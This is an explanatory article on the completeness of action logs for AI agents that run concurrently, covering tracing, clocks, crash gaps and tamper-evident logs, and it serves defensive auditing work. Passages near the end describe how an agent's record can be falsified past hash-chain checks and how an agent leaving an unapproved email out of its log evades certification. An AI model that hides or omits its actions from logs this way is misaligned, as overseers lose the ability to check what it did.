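# How complete are the action logs of AI agents that run concurrently?

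## What an agent's action log is and how its steps are linked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing and taking actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending an email. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, describes an agent as having access to external tools and being able to plan and carry out a task on its own. The agent's action log records its calls to the model and to tools, its messages to other agents, and the responses it received. After a run ends, this log is often the only evidence of what the agent did.

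A chronological list is enough to log an agent that does one thing at a time, because each entry is a fair guess at the cause of the next. Many agents now do several things at once. A model can request several tool calls in one turn, which the software around it runs in parallel. It can divide a task among subagents (further agents with their own instructions) that run simultaneously. It can also start a background job and finish before the job does. And a company may have many agents working on the same database at once, with nothing to coordinate them. The log then interleaves entries from different activities, so an entry may be unrelated to the one before it.

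### A clean-up that goes wrong

Suppose an employee asks an agent to clean up old customer records. (The case is invented, but nothing in it is exotic.) The agent starts three subagents in parallel. Subagent A lists duplicate records. Subagent B repairs records that lack a last-order date, which is what happens to customers who order by phone. Subagent C looks for customers who have stopped ordering, takes a blank date to mean "never ordered", and puts a deletion job on a queue, a waiting list from which other programs take work. Four minutes later a worker, an ordinary program with no model in it, runs the job and deletes 12,000 live records. A log with nothing missing would look like this:

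| Row | Start | Operation | Parent | Carried out by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00:00 | Request | none | Main agent, for the employee | "Clean up old customer records" |
| 2 | 14:00:02 | Model call | 1 | Main agent | Plan: three subagents at once |
| 3 | 14:00:05 | Subagent run | 1 | Subagent A | List duplicates; finds 310 |
| 4 | 14:00:05 | Subagent run | 1 | Subagent B | Fill in blank last-order dates |
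| 5 | 14:00:05 | Subagent run | 1 | Subagent C | Remove customers who no longer order |
| 6 | 14:00:31 | Database query | 5 | Subagent C | Last-order date is blank; returns 12,000 customers |
| 7 | 14:00:33 | Database update | 4 | Subagent B | Writes dates for the same 12,000 customers |
| 8 | 14:00:40 | Job put on queue | 5 | Subagent C | Delete these 12,000 customers |
| 9 | 14:01:10 | Reply | 1 | Main agent | "Old records are being removed" |
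| 10 | 14:04:40 | Job run | 8 | Worker, for subagent C | Takes the list from the queue |
| 11 | 14:04:41 | Database deletion | 10 | Worker, for subagent C | 12,000 records deleted |

No row records an error, since every operation did what its caller asked. The damage occurred because subagent C read the dates two seconds before subagent B repaired them. The same subagents would have done no harm if they had run one after the other, with B first.

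### Following one identifier through the run

Each row in the table is a span, the record of one operation. It has a start, an end, its own identifier and usually the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. A span without a parent, like row 1, is a root span. All the spans that share a trace identifier make up a trace, and the parent links join them into a tree. These terms come from *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010), which described how Google follows requests across its servers.

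This works only if the identifiers are passed along with the work. Engineers call the set of identifiers and labels that is passed along the "context", and they call passing it "context propagation". The method depends on what the work has to cross.

Inside one program, the context is a value in memory. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that programs in the language Go pass it explicitly from function to function, while OpenTelemetry's Java library keeps it in storage tied to the current thread (one line of execution within a program). When subagent C calls its query function, the tracing code looks up the trace identifier, records C's span as the parent, and opens a new span for row 6. Context in thread-bound storage can be lost when work moves to another thread, because the storage doesn't move with it. Google could solve this centrally because most of its developers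 used one common library for deferred work. With Dapper, that library stored the creator's context with each callback and restored it when the callback ran.

Now let the query go to a database tool on another machine. Memory does not cross a network, so the sender has to write the context into the message. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), the web standard for this, defines an HTTP header named traceparent. One of its examples reads:

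`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The leading 00 is the version. The long string is the trace identifier, the shorter one identifies the caller's span, and the final 01 is a flag that means the caller may have recorded this request. The receiving server keeps the trace identifier and opens its own span, with the caller's as parent. When it calls another server, it puts its own span's identifier in the parent field. Over three hops in W3C's example, the parent field changes from b7ad6b7169203331 to 00f067aa0ba902b7 to b9c7c989f97918e1, while the trace identifier stays the same. A server that finds an invalid trace identifier must ignore the header, and one that cannot read the version should start a new trace. A single faulty program can therefore split a trace in two while the request still goes through normally.

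Connecting steps across a queue is harder, because the sender may have finished long before the receiver starts. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for messaging spans* call for the sender to attach a "creation context" to each message, so that the receiver can connect its own span to it. By default this connection is a link, a looser reference than a parent, because a span can have only one parent and a worker may take twenty jobs from twenty requests in one batch. For a single message, the conventions also allow the creation context to be the parent, as in row 10. They do not specify how to attach the context to a message.

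If nobody attaches the context, the job still runs, but the worker's call to the database opens a new trace with a new identifier. Dang and colleagues, who work on the systems behind a large video platform, compare this to a parcel depot that forwards a package without scanning it, so the package arrives but its tracking record stops halfway. Rows 10 and 11 would then have no link to the earlier steps and would look just like a scheduled maintenance job, which correctly begins with no parent.

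Dang and colleagues argue against copying the whole context across every handoff, meaning every point where work passes from one line of execution to another. At each handoff, someone has to decide whether the later work belongs to the request at all, whether it may outlive the request, and whether it belongs to one request or several. The deletion job, for example, needs separate decisions about ancestry and time limits. It should keep its ancestry, since the employee's request caused it, but it should not inherit a time limit from a request that had ended three and a half minutes earlier.

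Even an unbroken tree can omit where an operation's data came from. Row 8 correctly has row 5 as its parent, because subagent C queued the job. But the 12,000 customer numbers came from row 6, and no link joins row 8 to row 6. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on tracing agents, separates the recorded pieces of a run (instructions, tool outputs, messages between agents) from its provenance, the typed relations among those pieces. A parent link is one such relation, and it shows which operation started which. The source of the data is another, but an ordinary trace includes it only if it can be worked out from the content of the spans.

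### Why a tracing system throws data away

Tracing is older than language-model agents. *X-Trace* (Fonseca, Porter and colleagues, 2007) used it to find faults in networked systems. In its opening example, a Wikipedia user edits a page, reloads it and sees the old version because a cache is serving a stale copy. The fault is hard to find because there are caches at several levels, and even where each server keeps a log, there is no common way to tell which entries belong to this user's request. X-Trace put one task identifier into the request and had every layer of the network pass it on. Dapper applied the same idea at Google, where one web search could involve thousands of machines and the usual problem was finding which one had slowed it down.

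A small sample is enough to answer that question. Sigelman and colleagues found that recording every request raised the average response time of a Google web search cluster by 16.3%, while recording one in 1,024 had no detectable effect. The first production version of Dapper kept about one trace in 1,024. Sigelman and colleagues argued that this was acceptable because, in a busy service, a notable pattern that occurs once will occur thousands of times.

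The arithmetic supports this for recurring patterns. If the system keeps each trace independently with probability 1/1,024, the chance of catching at least one instance of something that happens *n* times is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^*n*, which is about 99% for *n* = 5,000 but only about 0.1% for *n* = 1. The clean-up request happened once. Losing its trace wouldn't matter to an engineer hunting for slow queries, but it would leave an investigator without the evidence they need. Google recognized this problem for services with less traffic, which can handle tracing every request, and was moving to a scheme that adjusted the sampling rate to the traffic.

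Later systems are more selective about which spans they record. *An Online Probabilistic Distributed Tracing System* (Toslali, Qasim and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of traces from the Chinese company Alibaba in which 90% of spans were of no use in diagnosing performance. The paper's own system, Astraea, learns which spans are worth recording and mostly skips the rest. It found the source of artificial slowdowns 92% of the time with a quarter of the instrumentation switched on. Astraea scores a span by how much its duration varies, so a deletion, regardless of what it deletes, scores close to zero if it always takes forty milliseconds.

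A log can also leave out content. Dapper stored the names of the procedures that servers called on one another but not the data they passed, because engineers investigating a slow request had no legitimate reason to read users' information. Developers could add their own notes to a span. Under that rule, row 11 would show that a deletion took place and how long it took, but it would include the customer numbers only if a developer had added them.

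### Traces, audit logs and transcripts

Three kinds of record might cover the clean-up, each with a different author.

Tracing code inside each program along the route writes the diagnostic trace. The trace is a good record of timing and of which operation called which. It omits whatever sampling drops, any program that lacks the tracing code, and usually the data. Google could only estimate how much of its software its tracing system, Dapper, covered, because Dapper could not detect processes that produced no traces.

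The system that controls access to a resource, here the database, writes the security audit log. ApeiroRA, a reference architecture for cloud infrastructure, lists failed logins, permission changes, access to sensitive information and changes to data as typical entries. The database's log would record row 11 with an account name, a time and the fact that the database allowed the operation. It would not include the blank dates or subagent C's reading of them, because neither reached the database as an event to audit.

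The transcript is the sequence of one agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results, stored by the software that runs the agent. Subagent C's transcript would show that C took a blank date to mean "never ordered", and probably no other record would. But C's transcript ends soon after row 8, when the queue accepts the job, and it doesn't include the deletion, which a different program carried out later. It also doesn't include subagent B's repair two seconds after C's query, which belongs in B's transcript.

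In practice, the different kinds of record overlap. Redpanda's *How Observability Works*, the documentation of a commercial platform for running agents, uses "transcript" for a record that can cover several agents. The platform builds transcripts from trace data by keeping the agent-level spans and leaving the network-level ones in the raw trace. A span without a conversation identifier does not appear in any transcript. The platform also keeps a separate audit log of the accountable user, the affected resource and the decision to allow or deny. The documentation recommends the audit log for questions of accountability and transcripts for questions about model turns, tool calls and errors, so an investigation may need both.

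Audit logs differ most sharply from other logs in their delivery guarantee. ApeiroRA holds that software providers must guarantee the completeness of audit logs, though they need not do so for ordinary application logs, and that OpenTelemetry lacks the delivery guarantees this would require. The GitHub user mlenkeit (2024) proposed an OpenTelemetry working group to fill the gap. In the discussion, one reviewer suggested that an audit call given invalid information might have to raise an error instead of failing silently, which conflicts with OpenTelemetry's rule that its programming interface never raises errors. That rule makes sense for diagnosis, because a shop should keep taking orders when its tracing breaks. For a mass deletion, however, one might prefer that the job stop if no record of it can get through. In October 2025 the project's governance committee agreed that audit logging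 was in scope but declined to form the group, citing existing commitments. Members who maintain OpenTelemetry's data-collection software then offered to take up the delivery question with the proposers.

### Five kinds of completeness

A log can be perfect in one respect and useless in another, so its completeness has no single measure. Five respects matter for agents, and each can be illustrated by damaging the table above.

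A log is complete in its events if everything that happened has an entry. If row 11 were missing, for example because the database machine lost its trace data before sending it, the log would show that a deletion job started but not that anything was deleted. A reader could easily conclude that the job failed and the records still exist. Fonseca and colleagues warned of this error, noting that people may mistake missing trace data for a failure in the system under study.

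If row 11 is restored but the parent of row 10 is left blank, every event is present, so counting entries would not reveal a problem, but the link between the deletion and the request is missing. This is a broken link, and it makes row 10 an orphan span, which wrongly appears to be the start of something new. An investigator tracing the log forward from the employee's request would stop at row 9. Links can also be missing because the log format cannot record them. X-Trace arranged operations in a tree, and Fonseca and colleagues conceded that a tree cannot naturally represent several requests that merge into one, which is roughly what happens whenever a main agent waits for its subagents and combines their results.

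Order matters most for rows 6 and 7. If subagents B and C run on machines whose clocks disagree by three seconds, the log may show the repair before the query. C would then seem to have ignored good data, and a reader would suspect C's query when the real fault was the plan in row 2 to run both at once. Dapper could partly correct for clock differences between two machines in direct contact, since a request always leaves the client before it reaches the server. That correction does not help here because subagents B and C exchange no messages. Ordering events without a shared clock is a separate problem with its own theory.

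Without its last column, the table would still show a successful query, update and deletion, but not that the query had picked out blank dates. Such content is often missing because of how logging is set up. Redpanda's platform records full content by default but lets operators switch an agent to metadata only, which Redpanda advises for regulated or sensitive traffic. In OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents, the field for the instructions given to the model is opt-in, so a system can follow the conventions fully and still omit what the agent was told to do. The conventions are still changing. They had the status "Development" in April 2026, and Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported in June that the project had moved all its generative-AI conventions to a separate repository.

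The actor can be hard to identify. The database records the worker's account name, but every job from every agent and every scheduled task may use the same account. If row 11 lists only "worker", the entry is accurate but barely helps to establish who is answerable. Batching makes this worse because it can attach the wrong name. When Dapper traced a program that collected several requests and handled them together, only one of the traced requests appeared responsible for all the work. If the worker had combined subagent C's deletions with a routine job from the billing department, the log might have attributed all 12,000 deletions to billing.

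## What theory says about logging concurrent actions

### Before, after and neither

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, found a way to define "before" for machines that share no clock. In his model a system consists of processes that send one another messages. A process is a sequence of events, and sending a message and receiving one both count as events. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written *a* → *b*, in three cases:

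1. *a* and *b* belong to the same process, and *a* comes first.
2. *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is the receipt of that message.
3. There is an event *c* such that *a* → *c* and *c* → *b*.

Roughly, *a* → *b* means that information could have travelled from event *a* to event *b*, so *a* could have influenced *b*, though it may not have. If neither *a* → *b* nor *b* → *a* holds, the two events are concurrent.

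The relation leaves many pairs of events unranked, which makes it a partial order. In the invented clean-up, subagents B and C both took instructions from the main agent, so the main agent's plan happened before everything either of them did. B and C exchanged no messages after that, so C's sending of its query and B's sending of its repair are concurrent, even though they were two seconds apart on the wall clock. If the database counts as a process that handles one request at a time, rule 1 places its receipt of C's query before its receipt of B's repair. An investigator can therefore learn that C read before B wrote from the database's own sequence of events, but not from the two subagents' transcripts without trustworthy clocks.

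Most logs rely on timestamps instead. Suppose the race had been closer, with B writing 120 milliseconds after C read, and suppose B's machine has a clock that runs 200 milliseconds behind C's:

| Event | True time | Error of the local clock | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| C reads the blank dates | 14:00:31.000 | none | 14:00:31.000 |
| B writes the missing dates | 14:00:31.120 | 200 ms slow | 14:00:30.920 |

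When the log is sorted by timestamp, the repair appears 80 milliseconds before the query, although it happened afterward. This kind of reversal occurs whenever the later event is timestamped by the clock that is behind and the clocks differ by more than the true gap between the events. If an investigator knows only that the clocks agree to within 200 milliseconds, they can't establish the order of two entries from different clocks whose timestamps are less than 200 milliseconds apart.

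More accurate clocks shrink that window but don't eliminate it. Raynal and Singhal (1996) wrote that the internet's time protocol was accurate to a few tens of milliseconds, which they judged inadequate for capturing causality. An agent that issues several tool calls at once can easily start them within a millisecond of each other.

### Counting instead of timing

Lamport's alternative was a logical clock, a counter kept by each process. A process raises its counter between events and includes the current value in every message it sends. When it receives a message, it raises its counter above the message's value if it isn't already higher. So if *a* → *b*, then *a* has the lower number, and sorting a log by these numbers never puts an effect before its cause.

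A lower number doesn't, however, show that an event came first, and concurrent events may share a number. Lamport broke such ties with any fixed ranking of the processes, and noted that the resulting total order is not unique. In the clean-up, B and C could each reach the database call with their counters at 3. If the log breaks ties alphabetically, it lists B's repair first and gives the reader the same false account as the slow clock did, even though every counter worked correctly.

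Vector clocks remove this ambiguity. As Schwarz and Mattern (1992), in *Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations*, set out the rules, each process keeps a whole list of counters, one for every process in the system. It adds one to its own counter at each event and attaches the list to every message. On receiving a message, it also raises each of its other counters to the value in the message, wherever that value is higher. Leaving out the main agent and starting from zero, the race looks like this:

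| Event | B's counter | C's counter | Database's counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| C sends its query | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Database receives the query | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Database replies to C | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B sends its repair | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Database receives the repair | 1 | 1 | 3 |

One list is smaller than another if no entry is larger and at least one is smaller. Schwarz and Mattern prove that *a* → *b* holds exactly when *a*'s list is smaller than *b*'s. The lists for the two sendings are (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Neither is smaller than the other, so the sendings are concurrent. The two receipts are ordered, because (0, 1, 1) is smaller than (1, 1, 3).

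Vector clocks are most useful to an investigator for ruling out causes. They can show that two events are causally unrelated, which real time and Lamport's counters cannot do in general. An action outside the causal past of the deletion did not contribute to it, at least not through any channel that carried the lists. An action inside the causal past may or may not have contributed.

In the basic vector clock scheme, every message carries one counter for each process, so messages grow with the number of processes. Schwarz and Mattern describe ways to shrink them. A sender can transmit only the entries that have changed since its last message to the same receiver, or it can send only the position of the sending event in its own sequence and leave a program to compute the rest of the order afterwards. The number of steps this takes grows at most in proportion to the number of messages. For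 a log that people read only after an incident, accurate pointers and each process's own sequence are therefore enough. Full vectors are worth carrying when software has to act on the order during the run. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) describes such a design, in which every message between agents carries a vector clock and each agent evaluates conditions about its causal past as the workflow proceeds.

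All of this applies only to messages that the system tracks. In an example from Lamport, someone submits a request on computer A, then telephones a friend in another city, who submits a request on computer B. The friend's request can get the lower timestamp even though it was made later, because the phone call happened outside the system. No algorithm that uses only events inside the system can guarantee the right order. The same problem arises when one agent leaves a note in a shared file or a ticket and another reads it. Unless the tracing code treats the write and the read as a message, the agents' actions look concurrent. One of Lamport's remedies was for the caller to give the friend the first request's timestamp. The equivalent for agents is to store the writer's context with the note.

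Another approach is to reduce concurrency. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, Sterling (2026) imagines two agents with a joint budget of $100,000. Each knows only its own position, so one spends $45,000 and the other $60,000, and together they exceed the budget. In Sterling's design, agents can only propose changes. A single component with access to the whole state accepts or rejects each proposal and writes exactly one log entry per decision, so the log's order is the order of the decisions by construction. Under a rule against deleting customers with recent orders, such a component would probably have stopped the clean-up, because B's repair was four minutes old when the deletion ran. The proof does not cover the faithful recording of signals from outside the system, which Sterling leaves to the harness, the software that runs the agent.

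### The gap between acting and logging

Even a perfect ordering method can't order actions that were never logged. An agent that sends an email hands the message to a mail server and writes a log entry, and its machine can crash between the two steps.

If an agent logs each action after taking it, a crash between sending an email and logging it leaves no record of the email. Logging first avoids this, but a crash before the next log entry can leave a record of an email that may or may not have been sent. An uncertain record is better than a missing one, because an investigator at least knows which email to check.

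How many actions are missing from the log after a crash depends on how often the agent saves its records. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that software should record each event when it happens, rather than reconstruct the record when the workflow ends. If an agent saves its log only at the end of a run, a crash can erase the record of the whole run. Logging after every action limits the loss to actions in progress, though with twenty parallel tool calls that can be twenty actions.

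More careful programming doesn't close the gap. Suppose subagent C writes "about to delete 12,000 customers" to its log, issues the request, and crashes. The request may have been lost in the crash, or it may have reached the database and been carried out. C's disk holds the same bytes either way. A general lemma in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) states that if two possible histories leave identical records, and a claim is true in only one of them, no sound rule that reads only those records can decide the claim. Extra log entries leave the same problem at a different step. C must write a "request sent" entry either before or after sending the request, and a crash can come between the two. If C waits for the database's confirmation before writing the entry, that reply can get lost.

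The one exception is a log kept as a table in the same database as the customer records. A single transaction can then delete the customers and add the log entry, and the database guarantees that both happen or neither does. This guarantee covers only changes inside that database, not an email, a payment or a call to another company's service, because those systems don't commit together with the log. Protocols for committing across several systems exist, but every system has to take part, and the outside services that agents call usually don't support them.

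A missing outcome is also hard to tell from a late one. Lamport observed that without physical time, there is no way to distinguish a failed process from one that is pausing. In practice, software declares failure after a waiting period, which may be wrong. The deletion job in the clean-up waited in its queue for four minutes, so a monitor with a two-minute limit would have declared it failed before it started.

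Engineers can shorten the uncertain period and provide a way to resolve the uncertainty later. In the usual arrangement, the agent first writes an intent record containing the action, its arguments and a new identifier, called the idempotency key. It then sends the key with the request and, once the reply arrives, writes an outcome record under the same key. The outside system stores each key with its result. If a request arrives with a known key, the system returns the stored result instead of acting again.

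After a crash, the restarted agent looks for intents without outcomes. For each one, it can look up the key in the outside system or, if the action is still wanted, send the request again with the same key. Either way, it can then complete the log. Many payment services accept such keys. The method fails if the outside system ignores the key or no longer stores it. It also fails if the retry comes from the model instead of the harness, because a model that decides to "send that email again" will produce a new call with a new key, and the recipient can get two emails. Someone investigating a harmful deletion can't safely resend the request to check whether the deletion happened, so a service that can look up a key without performing the action is much more useful to them.

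The key can also be used to match records. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes an audit-trail pattern for agents, which writes an entry before an action, after it and on error. In the paper's sample code, which is only a sketch, the entry before the action holds a time, a session, the name of the action and the phase, while the error entry leaves the session at its default value. If two deletions run in parallel and one fails, those fields don't show which intent the error belongs to, but a key in every entry would.

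The same identifier can connect the agent's log to the outside system's. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues argue in *Always-On Agents* (2026) that an agent's outside effects, such as a partly completed purchase, must remain traceable to the internal state that authorized them. Zhao analyzes a hypothetical case where that link is missing. An agent sent an email under a policy that required a person's prior approval. The agent's log entry named no approval and lacked the identifier that would have matched it to other records, and the approval server had lost that hour's log in a storage migration. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and reporting a violation would be an error, because the approval may have been given even though no surviving record shows it.

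### Work with several causes

So far, each action has come from one request. Now suppose the clean-up worker collects jobs for five minutes, then sends the database a single deletion covering 12,000 customers submitted by subagent C, 40 closed accounts submitted by the billing department and 3 test records submitted by an engineer.

Happened-before can represent this case. In Schwarz and Mattern's model, an event has at most two direct predecessors, namely the previous event in its own process and, if the event is the receipt of a message, the sending of that message. Each receipt therefore adds one request to the worker's causal past, and all three requests are in the causal past of the combined deletion.

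If the worker records one of the three requests as the span's single parent, the log attributes all 12,043 deletions to that request, and the other two traces end at the queue. If the worker leaves the field blank, none of the three traces connects to the deletions. With a batch of twenty requests, a single parent omits 19 of the 20 connections, even if every handoff passed its context along.

Span links, the looser references that OpenTelemetry uses across queues, can point to all three requests. A span can carry a list of links, each containing another span's trace and span identifiers and, if needed, labels that describe the relation. The combined deletion starts its own trace with three links, so a reader can get from the deletion to each request. Links also suit the reverse of a fan-out. When the main agent merges the results of three subagents into one reply, the reply can keep the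 employee's request as its parent and link to the three subagent runs.

Three links on a deletion of 12,043 records don't show which records came from whom, so the worker has to record that separately, either as labels on the links or as one child span per job. Links also point backwards, from the combined deletion to the requests behind it, so an investigator who starts from the employee's request has to search the other traces for a link that refers to it. If the span for the combined deletion never reached the log, nothing in the request's own trace shows that it existed.

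Happened-before should not entirely replace parent links. When a worker runs jobs one after another, happened-before places every earlier job in the causal past of every later one, even if the jobs are unrelated. The same is true of the actions of an agent that has been running for a week. Since parent links miss some causes and happened-before includes events that weren't causes, a log needs links that somebody has deliberately set.

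### How broken links accumulate

If each handoff keeps the context with probability *q*, independently of the others, the context survives all *d* handoffs in a chain with probability *q*^*d*.

A chain can reach six handoffs without being long, as when an employee's app calls the main agent, which starts a subagent, which calls a tool server, which puts a job on a queue, from which a worker takes it and calls the database. At *q* = 0.98, the chance that the whole chain stays intact is 0.98^6, or about 89%. A run with five such chains and no shared steps has 30 handoffs, and the chance that all of them work is 0.98^30, or about 55%, so nearly half of such runs would have at least one broken link. For 99% of such runs to have no broken links, each handoff would have to work about 99.97% of the time, or fail about once in 3,000.

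A broken run typically leaves two intact pieces with one missing link between them, because the expected number of breaks in 30 handoffs is only 0.6 and the steps after a break usually pass on the new, wrong trace identifier unchanged. These pieces are of little help in finding out who caused the deletion, since any one of the six breaks separates the deletion from the employee's request.

The formula assumes that handoffs fail independently, but real ones often don't. Losses tend to come from code, which fails the same way every time. Suppose all 30 handoffs go through one queue library, which teams set up correctly 98% of the time. Then 98% of runs keep every link, rather than the 55% the formula predicts, and the other 2% lose them all. Overload has a similar effect because it breaks many links at once and none in quiet periods. If each handoff fails 2% of the time and we don't know how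 the failures are correlated, the chance that all 30 hold can be anywhere from 40% to 98%. It is 40% if no run ever has more than one failure, and 98% if all 30 handoffs always fail together.

Handoffs can also differ in reliability, and the product of their separate probabilities then replaces *q*^*d*. A chain with five handoffs at 99.9% and one at 50% survives about half the time. A measured company-wide rate of broken links therefore doesn't give the odds for any particular chain. If one old queue always drops the context and nothing else ever does, 98% of the company's handoffs may still work, yet every chain through that queue breaks.

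### What a log can prove about itself

Hash chains are the most common way to check whether a finished log is missing anything without having to trust whoever kept it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes it. Each entry in a chained log contains the hash of the previous entry, so if entry 3 is altered or removed, the hash stored in entry 4 no longer matches the entry before it. The log in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorizes agents' tool calls, also has numbered rows, and its checker reports whether the first break it finds is a gap in the numbering, a wrong predecessor or an altered row.

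The method detects this kind of tampering very well. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes 500 trials on ten-entry logs whose fingerprints depend on a secret key, and the check caught the tampering in all of them. The trials covered changed fields, a deleted middle entry, swapped entries, forged fingerprints, and a forged first entry spliced to the second.

A chain alone cannot reveal that the end of a log has been cut off, an attack that was not among the five. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), a paper on screening AI-written genome edits, explains that the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If subagent C's log has 40 entries and the last five are removed, the remaining 35 still verify. Someone who controls both the log and its checker can also edit an entry and recompute the whole chain. Either change can be detected only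 if someone else holds the number of entries and the latest hash. In *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), a report on an open-source logging package for agents, a witness outside the operator's control stores those two values at intervals.

A witness can confirm only entries that someone wrote. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which anchors its chains on a public blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it cannot guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent aider a hash chain over its own record, then made its harness falsify the record during the run. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

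Logs can omit tool calls even when nobody cheats. Dai and colleagues also ran SWE-agent, another coding agent, as released. Its harness accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the records lacked tool calls the model had made, either for this reason or because the harness rejected an argument. Hashing such a record would help detect later changes to it but would not reveal the missing calls.

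A chain also fixes the order of entries, but this is the order in which they were written, which can differ from the order in which the actions happened. If C's machine sends its entries in batches and B's sends each one immediately, B's repair may enter the chain before C's earlier query, and the chain will still verify with the two reversed.

Sequence numbers reveal accidental losses, but with concurrent agents each writer needs its own count. If subagent B's entries run 1, 2, 3, 5, then entry 4 was lost, no matter how B's entries interleave with C's. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes an architecture for forensic records of agents, with independent recorders at five points that agents have to pass: model calls, tool calls, messages to other agents, writes to memory and delegation. Each channel has its own running number, so an omission leaves a visible gap. The guarantee covers only the channels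 with a recorder. If the software numbers entries just before storage, an action that an earlier filter discarded also leaves no gap.

Sequence numbers also can't show whether entries are missing from the end of a log. A sequence that runs from 1 to 35 looks the same whether the writer stopped at 35 or the last five entries disappeared. For work that ends, the writer can add a closing record, such as "finished, 40 entries". If it's missing, the reader knows the log may be incomplete. For services that run for months without ending, the writer can send heartbeats, short records at fixed intervals that give the latest sequence number. If they arrive every ten seconds and the last one came at 14:00:50 with number 212, the trouble began within about ten seconds of that moment, and everything up to 212 should be present. The reader can't tell from the silence alone whether the agent crashed or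 only its logging did. Heartbeats also need to take the same route as the other entries, because heartbeats on a separate connection can keep arriving when the other entries don't.

Gaps and missed heartbeats don't reveal a subagent that never writes anything, because the reader doesn't know to expect entries from it. The reader needs a list of which subagents should have written entries. The main agent can supply this by recording each subagent it starts and the final count of entries from each.

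These devices depend on the writer trying to keep a complete log. Zhao proves that nothing similar works when the writer isn't trying to. Suppose every email in a history had approval, and then the agent sends one unapproved email and leaves it out of its log. The agent's entries, signatures and hashes don't change, so by the lemma on identical records, no sound rule can certify from them that every email had approval. The proof also covers checkpoints of those entries kept by an outside party. Disproving that every email had approval is easier, because it takes only one authenticated email and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it.

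Certification therefore needs a second record, which someone else writes at a point the action has to pass through. Dai and colleagues kept such a record outside the harness. It covered what passed between the harness and the model and which programs ran, and they compared it with the harness's record in both directions. On runs with a model new to the test, under rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. A second record can still leave unclear who acted. In Zhao's constructed case, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The gateway's record establishes that the fourth email was sent, but people could use the account too, so either the agent or one of them may have sent it.

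## Experiments on sampling, overload and the recovery of missing links

It is hard to measure what is missing from a large system's log because nobody who runs the system knows exactly what a complete log would contain. In a laboratory, researchers can generate the requests themselves, decide which ones a good log should capture, raise the load and count what the log records. Most of these tests use web applications built from services, which are small programs that call one another over a network to answer a user's request.

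### Keeping 1% of the traces

Head sampling selects which requests to record as they arrive. The tracing code gives each request a trace identifier and draws a random number. At a rate of 1%, one request in a hundred is flagged for recording. The flag travels with the context, and each program along the route records spans only if the flag is set. This is meant to keep either the whole trace or none of it, and an unflagged request adds almost no overhead. Real rates are often below 1%. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefit of Hindsight*, report that Jaeger, a widely used open-source tracing system, keeps 0.1% of traces by default and that some companies keep 0.001%.

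If an incident involves five agents, each working on a separate request with its own trace, the chance that at least one of the five traces survives at a 1% sampling rate is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. The chance that all five survive is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. When any traces survive, there is a 98% chance that the investigator will have only one.

Broken links make this worse because each new trace gets its own draw. If the queue in the clean-up example loses the context, the log will contain both the employee's request and the deletion once in 10,000 times instead of once in 100. Developers can avoid separate draws by computing the sampling decision from an identifier that related traces share, such as a project number. The log would then keep all five traces 1% of the time instead of once in ten billion times, but 1% is still too low to be much use.

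Tail sampling chooses which traces to keep after their spans have been collected. Every program records every span and sends it to a collector, which groups the spans by trace identifier, waits for more to arrive, and then applies rules such as "keep errors" or "keep the slowest requests". According to Zhang and colleagues, tail samplers typically wait only ten seconds. The clean-up began at 14:00:00, so with that wait the collector would have applied its rules at about 14:00:10, before subagent C queried the database and more than four minutes before the deletion. A longer wait wouldn't help if the rule looks for errors, since no step of the clean-up produced one. A rule that keeps every trace containing a deletion would help only if someone thought of it in advance and the collector held every trace until the work had finished.

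### Recording everything and collecting little

Much of the cost of tail sampling comes from sending every span to the collector and processing it there. Writing a span into a machine's own memory is cheap by comparison. Zhang and colleagues built a tracing system called Hindsight around this difference. They call the method retroactive sampling and compare it to a car's dash-cam, which saves its footage only after a jolt. It works in five steps:

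1. Every program writes all its spans into a fixed area of memory on its own machine, 1 GB by default.
2. A request carries the address of the machine it came from, and the next machine stores that address as a "breadcrumb".
3. When a program detects a symptom, such as an error or an unusually slow response, it fires a trigger with the request's trace identifier.
4. A coordinator follows the breadcrumbs from machine to machine, and each machine sends its part of the trace to the collector.
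5. If no trigger fires, newer data eventually overwrites the trace.

The main test ran a simulated application of 93 services, with call patterns taken from Alibaba's published traces, on a cluster with 544 processor cores. The test software marked a random 1% of requests as problem cases when they finished, so the researchers knew which traces each method should have kept. They raised the load up to 14,000 requests per second.

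| Method | Marked requests captured complete | Loss of peak throughput | Highest network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | About 1% | Almost none | 1.4 MB/s |
| Tail sampling | About 100% at 1,000 requests per second, 71% at 2,000, 28% at 3,000 | 14% | 78 MB/s |
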